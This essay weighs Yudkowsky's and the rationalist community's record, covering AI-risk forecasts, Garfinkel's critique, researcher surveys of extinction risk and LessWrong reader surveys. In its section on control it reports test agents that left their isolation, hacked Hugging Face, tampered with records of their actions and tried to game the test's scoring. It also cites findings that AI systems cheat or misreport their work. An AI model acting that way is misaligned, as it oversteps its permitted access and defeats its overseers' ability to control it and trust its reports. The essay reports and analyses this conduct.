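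Yudkowsky had called natural selection a slam-dunk and made atheism one of his anchors, so by 2016 Falkenstein was failing Yudkowsky's test. Yudkowsky could hardly have predicted this, since Falkenstein says he had been an atheist for most of his life, and it doesn't refute Falkenstein's work on risk. But Falkenstein was on Yudkowsky's own list, which makes him a counterexample to the idea of a correct contrarian cluster. He also described himself as a big fan of Yudkowsky, so reading the Sequences had not prevented his change of view.

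### Better than chance, but usually wrong

Lewis judges that admired contrarians beat chance but are wrong more often than right, and both can be true. Suppose specialists are wrong in 5 per cent of the cases where an outsider challenges them. A contrarian who is right in 20 per cent of such cases is right four times as often as the average challenger, but still wrong 80 per cent of the time.

Such a person is worth reading, but their claims need checking. A reader of Aaronson's review complained that Yudkowsky suspects everyone's motives except his own. Aaronson replied that many people see themselves as the only unbiased observer, and that the interesting ones are right in at least a few cases. He thought a few cases were enough to make someone worth listening to, especially if one can predict from the topic when they will be right. The examples here tentatively suggest one such pattern.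 Yudkowsky did best on Japan and infant formula, where he backed one group of specialists against an institution, and worse on diet, where he backed a journalist against most of a field.

These examples cannot confirm Lewis's figure, however. If we leave out the zombie question, which nobody can settle, and count diet as a failure and Japan and infant formula as successes, Yudkowsky was right in two cases out of three. The chance of that is 19 per cent for someone who is right 30 per cent of the time, and 43 per cent for someone who is right 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 2.3 in favour of the higher rate, so an outsider who initially thought the two rates equally likely would become only about 70 per cent confident in the higher one.

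Even this is too generous, because the examples are not a random sample. Yudkowsky picked Japan and infant formula for a book about beating the experts, and an author with a poor record could also have found two good cases. Without them, diet is the only settled case left, and it is discussed largely because critics like Hallquist kept returning to it. A critic could find one bad mistake in almost anyone's record. The scoring is also arbitrary. Diet could count as a partial success if Yudkowsky gets credit for distrusting low-fat advice, and Japan could count as a partial failure because it missed its inflation target.

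A reader of Yudkowsky's 2009 post suggested a better test, which was to collect fifty contrarian predictions about the coming year and see which came true. Someone who is right 30 per cent of the time would get about 15 right, and someone who is right 60 per cent of the time would get about 30. Luck would seldom move either score by more than seven, so the two could usually be told apart by their scores.

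## AI risk: the early claims and who shares the concern now

The rationalist community's warning about AI combined several claims. Yudkowsky and his colleagues claimed that AI would become extremely capable this century and that people would find it hard to control. They expected a sudden jump from modest to superhuman ability, and thought it would come from new insights more than from computing power. By 2022 Yudkowsky had added that disaster was almost certain. Some of these claims could be right and others wrong, and by 2026 they had fared very differently.

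### How capable AI has become

The claim about ability has held up best. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that in 2023 AI systems could complete only AI research tasks that take a person seconds, and that the best systems now complete some that take experts hours or days. By Anthropic's own count, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The same paper also lists serious weaknesses. AI systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat or misreport their work, and OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

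The claim can't be confirmed yet, since the century has more than seventy years left, but AI researchers have been moving towards it. The research group AI Impacts has polled them since 2016 about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they saw a 50 per cent chance of this by 2061 in the first survey, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest answers, from December 2024. These dates are uncertain. When the survey asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098, and the researchers who ran it cannot fully explain the gap.

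The rationalists also had more company on this point than their reputation suggests. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave an even chance of this by 2040–2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Bostrom was one of the first contributors to Overcoming Bias, and some respondents came from conferences on human-level AI, which probably attract enthusiasts. Still, even a decade ago it was hardly eccentric to forecast capable AI within the century, and the early writers stood out because they expected it to be dangerous.

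### Whether people can control it

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Chan and colleagues report that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and outwit it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

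The agents broke in to get a good score, and nothing suggests that they meant to hurt anyone. Yudkowsky described this kind of harm in his best-known line about AI, which is that it neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". A leading company had every reason to prevent a break-out and still failed, which is good evidence that controlling AI is hard.

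It is weaker evidence for the early writers' other beliefs about control. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, so they went beyond their instructions without inventing a wholly new goal. People also found out and stepped in. Yudkowsky expected a superhuman system to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, leaving engineers only one attempt. So far, engineers have had many attempts. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of which aren't known to have done real harm. A supporter of Yudkowsky can answer that lessons from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Chan and colleagues do find recent systems harder to oversee than older ones, but nobody has yet had to control a machine that is generally smarter than people.

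### A brain in a box in a basement

Yudkowsky gave his fullest account of the jump in his 2008 debate with Hanson. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes Yudkowsky's scenario of "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has a few deep insights, works on them for a while, and writes a program clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson asked whether he meant that the economy might grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that this applied only to the final stage, once the AI had nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). He expected some years of progress before the critical point.

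One of his reasons was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind must be fairly short. Another was that a modest change in architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, who do no science. Garfinkel considers these arguments weak. A short program can still need enormous computing power to learn anything.

Computing power turned out to matter a great deal. AI companies now invest more, relative to the size of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, according to Chan and colleagues. Progress over the last few years has been fast but mostly steady, and the public has used the results along the way. The early claim that has held up worst is that insight would matter more than computing power. Hanson had told Yudkowsky that he was underrating both computing power and "content", meaning data. But Hanson also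 praised Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky has since written that AI advanced faster and earlier in the 2010s than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. That is true, but it doesn't support the claim that insight would matter more than computing power.

Whether there will be a sudden jump is still an open question, and Chan and colleagues take the possibility seriously. They describe a loop in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and produce better systems, which then do that work faster. But good ideas also get harder to find, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in a year. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, would take four and a half years if each took 20 per cent less time than the one before, and 26 years if each took 20 per cent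 longer.

Economists express the balance as r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

The loop may stall if testing new ideas takes ever more computing power as AI systems grow. A large training run can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. The evidence on all of this is thin, and Olson notes that the authors call an intelligence explosion far from certain. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a Georgetown University research centre, describes a more mundane reading, in which AI tools help researchers much as modern programming languages did when they replaced machine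 code.

Mainstream researchers therefore worry about a slower and far more expensive jump in AI capability than the one Yudkowsky described. It would take months or years, inside a company with enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Yudkowsky was right to take the feedback loop seriously, though he was probably wrong about nearly all the details of how it would happen.

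### Garfinkel's review of the record

Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance at Oxford, wrote his review after Yudkowsky announced in 2022 that the most humanity could hope for was to "die with dignity". In it, he asked how much weight people should give to Yudkowsky's word. Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high. He had discussed gaps in the classic arguments, including the brain in a box, in an interview two years earlier, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020).

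The clearest failures come from Yudkowsky's youth. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and to wipe out humanity by default. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded the institute that became MIRI. The reasoning was that superintelligence had to come first, because only a superintelligence could manage the danger. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute also announced Flare, a programming language that was supposed to solve problems no other language realistically could, but little seems to have come of it.

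Garfinkel's later examples are more open to dispute because the outcome is still unknown. Yudkowsky recalls that his credence in doom was around 50 per cent in the early 2010s. Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time could not support that high a figure, since they usually started from the assumption of a sudden jump, which nobody had properly defended. He also counted Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments as a mistake. It bothered him most that Yudkowsky, as far as he knew, had never publicly taken this record into account.

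Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were "cherry-picked", and readers criticized the selection. One complained that the post was a list of failures, when its title had led them to expect a balanced analysis. Another thought that forecasting human-level AI by 2020 had been aggressive in 2000 but not crazy, because computing and research might have advanced much faster than they did.

Ngo made the most substantial objection. He wrote that most people with clean track records have them because they never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had proved one of the best people in the world at finding such ideas. As evidence, he cited effective altruists' strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. But that shift is weak evidence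 if people moved out of deference, and Garfinkel worried that many had.

Garfinkel replied that someone can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable credences. Shah, who took his side, illustrated why the credences matter with the example of a donor considering work to prevent a pandemic that could end humanity. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone anyway, the work loses half its value. If the chance is 99.99 per cent, a figure Shah had heard attributed to Yudkowsky, the work keeps only one ten-thousandth of its value. A donor who defers to the second number will give the money to something else.

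In his original post, Garfinkel gave about a 50 per cent chance that he would end up wanting to correct something, and he did. He later wrote that his main conclusion lacked support because he had not shown how to weigh a poor record against Yudkowsky's long experience. He also said he should have explained how he found his examples, which had come to mind after he read through old white papers and mailing lists. In hindsight, he would have narrowed his criticism of the sudden jump to say that nobody in the 2000s had grounds for great confidence in it, and he would have qualified or dropped the example about coherence arguments.

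He stood by the charge of a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. Some readers had compared the nanotechnology forecast to a silly school essay, but the forecaster went on to found an organisation to avert the predicted disaster. He also denied that the first person to develop an idea is the best judge of whether it is true, since that person may have got there early by being more confident than the evidence allowed. One of his examples was many-worlds.

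Garfinkel went looking for Yudkowsky's mistakes, so an outsider can't use his list to judge how often Yudkowsky is wrong. But the list includes two confident forecasts of imminent upheaval that failed, and both closely resemble the forecast Yudkowsky is making now. These failures are a good reason to assign lower probabilities than he does, but they aren't evidence about whether AI can escape control, a question many other people now have views on.

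### How far the concern has spread

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar and discussed how to reassure the public. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was short enough for people who agreed on little else to sign, and it gave no probability of extinction.

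Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the evidence. Its February 2026 edition treats loss of control as a serious possibility on which experts disagree. In July, staff at AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that development should slow. The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared at the end of that month. It has more than twenty authors, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They write that loss of control could, at the extreme, end in human extinction.

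Some current and former staff of AI companies have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. He gave the figure in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of the leading companies. SMARTmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put them at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented.

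The AI Impacts survey reaches well beyond such circles. In its latest round, answered in December 2024 and published in September 2026, researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 per cent that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A year earlier, the mean was 16.2 per cent and the median 5 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of those who answered some version of the question put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

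AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true average could be much lower. For example, if the 90 per cent who did not reply would have averaged 5 per cent, the average for everyone would be 6.3 per cent. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers tried to prevent this bias by hiding the topic in the invitation, paying respondents and sending many reminders. Self-selected groups can give very different answers. Before a public event at Harvard on the existential risk from AI, the audience gave a mean of 50.5 per cent to a similar question.

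Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions assumed the doomers' perspective. His complaint has some merit, because AI Impacts began as a project of MIRI. People who would never have thought of extinction may write down 5 per cent when asked about it. The rise in the median from one survey to the next is harder to explain this way, because the question was the same both times.

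*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems. Researchers could want this at almost any estimate of the probability of extinction, since even a small chance may be reason enough to slow down.

### LeCun, Marcus and the case for doubt

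Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but has signed none of these statements. He argues that language models do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, so superhuman AI will need a different design. He also sees no reason for a clever machine to want to dominate anyone, because people got that drive from evolution and engineers need not build it in. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they did jet engines, by improving the design step by step.

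LeCun's point about motives is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a machine that craves power. It works less well against the Hugging Face case, in which agents broke into a company without any such craving. His comparison with jet engines holds only if each step is small enough to learn from. The steps have been small enough so far, which counts in his favour, but an intelligence explosion would make them larger.

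Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable and don't reason soundly. Chan and colleagues report many of the same faults. In 2022 Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which is hard to reconcile with what AI systems have learned to do since. Even so, he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. An unreliable machine with access to important computers can do a lot of damage without being superhuman.

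Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in the late summer of 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of the leading companies. This could be because company staff see unreleased systems before anyone else does, or because they work among people who talk about superintelligence every day, for employers who raise money on the promise of it. The 25 are a poor guide to opinion in general, because 157 other people declined or ignored the invitation and ten of the participants came through personal contacts.

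### What moved the converts

By his own account, Hinton came to agree with Yudkowsky through his own research, so his agreement gives an outsider more evidence than if he had simply read Yudkowsky and believed him. For decades he had thought that machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. In 2023 he said that he no longer thought so, and left Google so that he could speak freely. He had been trying to make computers learn more like brains and came to suspect that digital networks already had the better method, a question few people are better placed to judge. Thousands of copies of one network can each study something different and then share what they have learned almost instantly, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words.

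Bengio says he began to take AI risk seriously in the winter of 2022–23 because of ChatGPT. He already knew the argument, which other people had developed, from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, but it had not alarmed him much when he read it. He later told an audience that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, "but it might be just in a few years", as quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He has also spoken of his fears for his grandchild.

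Russell's interest is older than the rationalist community. In their 1995 AI textbook, he and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if the field succeeded. He writes in *Human Compatible* that he became seriously concerned in 2013, while on sabbatical in Paris, after thinking about what gives human life its value. By then he knew Yudkowsky's work, which the 2010 edition of the textbook cites. He could also draw on Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and on Good, who had written his paper on the intelligence explosion by 1964, fifteen years before Yudkowsky was born.

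These accounts suggest that the converts' agreement is more independent on some claims than on others. Hinton and Bengio judged for themselves how soon AI will be capable, based on systems they understood better than almost anyone. But to explain why a capable AI might be dangerous, they adopted an argument that had circulated for years and that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had done much to spread. They still had to find the argument sound, and both had long ignored or discounted it, so their agreement counts for more than that of people who accepted it at 19. All three accounts may also be a little neater than what happened.

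Horvitz chaired the 2009 panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and he has now co-written the paper that asks governments to prepare for one. He may never have shared all of the panel's doubts, but it is hard to attribute his support for the new paper to the influence of a blog. Andrew Barto, who helped to found reinforcement learning, is also a co-author. Some of the other co-authors do have ties to the community. Chan works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, the original home of Overcoming Bias. Sören Mindermann had written with Ngo about the same danger in 2022.

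The staff of AI companies are the least independent group. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic. Jeffrey Ladish, the only former Anthropic employee in Palisade's interviews, founded Palisade. Several of Anthropic's founders moved in effective altruist circles. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Many of the people who now warn about AI entered the field because of earlier warnings, so a hundred of them should count as far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

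Insiders do have something to add, because they have watched the systems up close. Someone who joined a company ten years ago expecting trouble could have been reassured by what they saw, so an outsider learns more from how that person's view has changed than from the view itself. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long disagreed with Yudkowsky about sudden jumps, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. But people who have become less worried seldom resign in public or give interviews about it. Mary Phuong of DeepMind raised a different problem in her interview with Palisade, telling viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

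In a 2019 review of Chivers's book, Aaronson gave four reasons why he had moved closer to the rationalists. They had stood by him when he was under attack online, he admired Scott Alexander's writing, AI had made astounding progress, and researchers on AI risk had begun to publish papers he found interesting. He noted that the first reason was not evidence about whether a dangerous AI would be built, and the same is true of the second. A commenter thought that this made a weak case for joining an intellectual movement. Aaronson had conceded little, since he still did not know whether AI would threaten civilisation even in the next 500 years.

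### Ten per cent and ninety-five per cent

Belief in AI risk is no longer contrarian, though near-certainty about it still is, as a list of stated probabilities shows. The figures for individuals come from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which collected them from other lists. The 25 per cent figure is the median answer from 59 attendees of a February 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields.

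| Who | Stated chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | over 95% |
| Christiano | 46% |
| Attendees of the 2026 safety summit (median) | 25% |
| Bengio | 20% |
| Hinton | 10–20% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (median) | 10% |
| LeCun | under 0.01% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of power, and they have different periods in mind. But the gap between Yudkowsky's estimate and the others is too large to be a matter of definitions. Even among people who devote their careers to such risks, the typical estimate is about a quarter of his.

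The forecast depends on three steps. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance of superhuman AI this century, a 40 per cent chance that its makers then lose control of it, and a 50 per cent chance that the loss of control is fatal or permanent. Multiplied together, these give 18 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the three would have to average more than 98 per cent. Evidence from the past two years has made superhuman AI this century more probable and gives some support to the idea that its makers would lose control, but hardly anything has happened that bears on whether that loss would be fatal or permanent.

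Yudkowsky rejects this calculation. He thinks nearly all paths lead to disaster, so it is a mistake to multiply the probabilities of the steps along one path. He compares the problem to predicting what will happen to an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can predict how each molecule will move, but everyone knows the ice will melt. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because we don't understand advanced AI as well as we understand heat, and nobody has yet observed a superhuman machine as people have observed melting ice.

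LeCun makes the same mistake in the other direction. By putting the risk at 0.01 per cent, he too claims to know a great deal about machines that don't exist. Hinton is more modest about his own number. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, he said this was not an unreasonable estimate, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

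## What surveys show about how the beliefs hang together

LessWrong has surveyed its readers in most years since 2009, so outsiders can check how many of them hold the beliefs that the site's best-known writers argue for. The surveys also give some idea of whether the same people tend to hold these beliefs together, and whether spending time in the community leads people to adopt them. If it does, a large number of believers is little evidence that the beliefs are true.

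### How far readers agree

The figures below are credences. Not everyone answered every question, and in 2024 only 218 people gave a figure for many-worlds.

| Survey | Respondents | Many-worlds, mean | Cryonic revival, mean | Cryonic revival, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,090 | 56.5% | 21.1% | 10% |
| 2012 | 1,195 | 51.6% | 18.5% | 8% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 47.6% | 22.3% | 10% |
| 2023 | 558 | 50.1% | 22.8% | 10% |
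| 2024 | 279 | 48.5% | 21.7% | 10% |

Respondents disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. *2011 Survey Results* (2011) reports a median credence of 65 per cent for the question it labels "The Many Worlds hypothesis is true", but a quarter of the answers were 30 per cent or lower and another quarter were 80 per cent or higher. By 2023 the median had dropped to 50 per cent, and a quarter of the answers were 20 per cent or lower.

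Readers agree much more about God than about many-worlds. In 2011 at least three quarters of them gave God's existence a probability of 1 per cent or less. Yudkowsky had listed both atheism and many-worlds as slam-dunks, but his readers treated only atheism as one. A credence of 50 per cent in many-worlds is about what one gets after allowing for both Aaronson's doubt about gravity and the rival interpretations. So the charge of overconfidence fits Yudkowsky but not his typical reader, though it may also fit the quarter of readers most confident in many-worlds.

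The 2014 survey's cryonics question asked how likely an average person frozen today is to be restored to life one day, provided that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Average Probability of Cryonics Working in LessWrong Survey* gives the full wording. This condition excludes one way cryonics could fail, so respondents' overall estimates of revival would be lower. The mean is about twice the median because a minority gave much higher estimates.

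Only 4.3 per cent of readers had signed up for cryonics in 2011 and 5 per cent in 2024, but these rates are far higher than those outside the community. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counts 47 customers among 2,565 respondents, when only about 2,500 people in the world had signed up, and puts the rate at about 50,000 times what one would expect. In the same survey, 14 per cent of those who answered a question about the site's faults named its support for cryonics as one of their main frustrations.

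LessWrong readers did not agree about AI risk either, though it was the danger that the site's founder was working to prevent. In the 2012 survey, only 13.5 per cent of respondents chose AI as the disaster most likely to kill more than 90 per cent of humanity before 2100, against 23 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 14.5 per cent for environmental collapse. AI's share in 2011 was slightly higher, at 16.5 per cent. Respondents that year put the chance of such a disaster at about one in three on average, but most of them expected a cause other than AI.

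### Who fills in the forms

All the respondents volunteered. Someone who finds the site cultish and leaves after a week will not take the survey, and a devoted member may miss it too. Alexander, who ran the 2012 survey, knew people close to the community who had not heard of the survey until he mentioned it, and others whose lives arguably revolved around the community but who had never taken it. About half of the 2012 respondents had never posted anything. In 2024, 27 per cent had written a post that the site promoted to its front page, so that survey probably reached an unusually committed group.

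Some answers are jokes or mistakes. To catch these, the organiser of the 2023 survey asked whether Barack Obama is secretly a hippopotamus, and two respondents were practically certain that he is. In other years some respondents gave probabilities as decimals instead of the required percentages, so an answer of .01 could mean 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. Medians are therefore safer than means.

The surveys also have no control group, which matters most for judging whether two beliefs go together. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 100 believe in many-worlds and 100 in cryonics, with no connection between the two beliefs. Ten people will hold both, 90 only the first and 90 only the second. Now suppose that a website attracts everybody who holds at least one of the beliefs, and nobody else. Only ten of its 100 believers in many-worlds also believe in cryonics, compared with all of its other 90 members.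 In a survey of the site, believing in many-worlds would appear to make people less likely to believe in cryonics. Real websites don't filter people so neatly, but the example shows why a correlation among LessWrong's readers may be very different from the one in the general population.

### Whether the same people hold them

Alexander looked for correlations in the 2012 answers and found two clusters. One consisted of God, revealed religion and the supernatural. The other, which he called a "scifi cluster", contained cryonics, drugs against ageing, many-worlds, aliens, the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and catastrophic risk. Global warming seemed to belong to it as well, which puzzled him. Men gave much higher probabilities than women to the beliefs in this cluster. For example, men gave a 24 per cent chance that someone now alive will reach 1,000, while women gave 10.5 per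 cent.

This is the closest to direct evidence that people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others, but it is weak. Alexander did not report how strong the correlations were. The question about catastrophe covered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, so the answers can't show whether people who accept many-worlds also worry about AI in particular. However, a reader who analysed the previous year's data in the comments on *2011 Survey Results* found no correlation between people's credence in cryonics and their credence in a catastrophe.

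If the cluster is real, a taste for science fiction would explain it at least as well as a talent for finding neglected truths. A person who simply enjoys science-fiction ideas would score high on all of them, including aliens and the simulation idea, which were not on Yudkowsky's list of certainties.

None of these surveys is the poll of educated outsiders that Yudkowsky proposed in 2009, and the published analyses report no correlation between many-worlds and AI risk. A survey of readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, could come closer because the readership is large. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, about 5,500 of whom let Alexander publish their answers. Nearly 44 per cent of those asked did not identify as rationalists and only 13 per cent did so without reservation, so such a survey could provide a comparison group, though its members would still be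 people who like Alexander's writing.

A separate survey of the same blog's readers, with about 2,550 respondents, covered only cryonics. Their median estimate of the chance that an average customer will be revived was 1 per cent, a tenth of the usual LessWrong figure. Part of the gap must come from the wording, because this survey's question did not include the assumption that civilisation survives. Respondents' scores on a short quiz about neuroscience and cryobiology did not correlate with how favourably they viewed cryonics, although the 45 who had signed up did slightly better than the rest on cryobiology. For most respondents, then, both enthusiasm for cryonics and scepticism about it depended on something other than knowledge of the relevant science.

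### Whether time in the community produces them

To compare committed members with casual ones, the reader who analysed the 2011 data combined years in the community, how much of the Sequences someone had read, and karma (the points users earn when others vote for their posts and comments). Among the 822 respondents who had answered in percentages, those with stronger ties to the community gave many-worlds a higher credence, were more likely to name AI as the greatest threat, and expected superhuman AI sooner. But they gave cryonics a lower credence, even though they were more likely to have signed up for it or to be considering it.

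In the 2012 survey, people who had been in the community longer again gave many-worlds a higher credence. This fits the suspicion that readers got the belief from Yudkowsky's essays. The same survey asked whether respondents could solve the Schrödinger equation. The 175 who said they could gave many-worlds 54.3 per cent on average, and the others gave it 51.3 per cent. A gap that large would turn up by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two groups did not differ. People who can solve the equation have not necessarily thought about what it means, and a survey of this size could have missed a difference of a few points. Still, belief in many-worlds was more clearly linked to time in the community than to reported ability to solve the equation.

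Other figures count against simple indoctrination as an explanation. The share of respondents who had read nearly all of the Sequences rose from 23 per cent in 2011 to 41 per cent in 2024, while mean credence in many-worlds fell by eight points. The two surveys mostly sampled different people, so the comparison is rough. But if reading the essays reliably persuaded people of many-worlds, one would expect the mean to rise.

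The surveys also provide some evidence on whether membership cures overconfidence, which Overcoming Bias was founded to fight. In 2011 respondents guessed the year Newton published his *Principia* and stated how sure they were. They were 34 per cent confident on average and right 42 per cent of the time, so if anything they were underconfident. In 2012 they had to name Thomas Bayes's birth year to within 20 years. Those who were about 50 per cent sure were right only 17 per cent of the time. Alexander found that the roughly 210 respondents with at least two years in the community and 100 points of karma did just as badly.

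A single question is a poor test of calibration, because everyone may make the same mistake. For example, people asked when Bayes was born (1701) tend to guess too late if they associate his name with modern statistics. The 2023 survey was a little better because it had half a dozen questions. The organiser graded 80 people by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't). Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. The average was 0.213. Those who had read nearly all of the Sequences scored 0.212, and those with more than five years in the community scored 0.202. The organiser didn't consider the differences meaningful. If the training makes people better judges of their own certainty, the effect is too small for these surveys to detect.

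### Thirteen per cent of veterans, no newcomers

The oddest result from 2011 was that committed members were less confident that cryonics would work but more likely to have signed up for it. Alexander looked for the same pattern in the next two surveys. In the 2013 data he compared 93 newcomers, who had joined less than six months earlier and had no karma, with 134 veterans, who had been members for over two years and had more than 1,000 karma points. Newcomers gave revival a 21 per cent chance on average, and veterans gave it 15 per cent. Yet none of the newcomers had signed up, while 13 per cent of the veterans had. Nearly half of the newcomers flatly rejected signing up, compared with a quarter of the veterans.

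Critics had argued that rationalists must be gullible because they sign up for cryonics far more often than other people, even though it is unlikely to work. Alexander thought his figures refuted this, since training seemed to make people more sceptical. He explained the sign-ups with a story about a badly run lottery that sells only ten tickets, at a dollar each, for a prize of a million dollars. Each ticket has an expected profit of $99,999. One man works this out but goes home because he believes only fools play the lottery. Another does the same calculation and buys all ten tickets. The second man is no better at estimating the odds, but he takes the result seriously enough to act on it, and Alexander thought veterans had learned to do the same.

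He added that this habit is not always a virtue, since someone who keeps falling for proofs that 1 equals 2 is better off ignoring them. One commenter pointed out that many people outside the community also act on strange ideas. The commenter had known some who gave up their microwave ovens after hearing that microwaved water kills plants.

The difference in credence was weak to begin with, since a gap of that size would appear by chance nearly one time in ten. The 2012 data showed a gap in the same direction, 15 per cent against 12, but the two surveys must have included many of the same veterans. When Alexander compared the 2012 answers with time in the community, without splitting people into two groups, he found no effect on the cryonics answers.

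Mitchell Porter, who had criticised Yudkowsky's physics, then separated the veterans who had signed up from those who had not. Those who had signed up put the chance of revival at 26 per cent on average, and the others put it at 12 per cent. If 13 per cent of a group average 26 and the rest average 12, the overall average is just under 14, close to the figure Alexander had reported. So his veterans were a hopeful minority who had signed up and a doubtful majority who had not, rather than a group of sceptics who bought contracts anyway.

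Porter's split explains the average but not the difference in behaviour, so something other than optimism must separate the two groups. In 2011 a quarter of all respondents gave revival at least a 30 per cent chance. If the newcomers' answers were spread similarly, about 23 of them were at least as hopeful as the typical veteran customer, yet none had signed up.

One obvious explanation is time, since the average newcomer had been reading the site for 1.3 months. Anyone who first heard of cryonics there had hardly had a chance to compare providers and arrange life insurance. Selection is another possible explanation, and it would not require experience on the site to have changed anyone. The people who were still active after four and a half years may always have been more interested in transhumanism than those who arrived later, many of them through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

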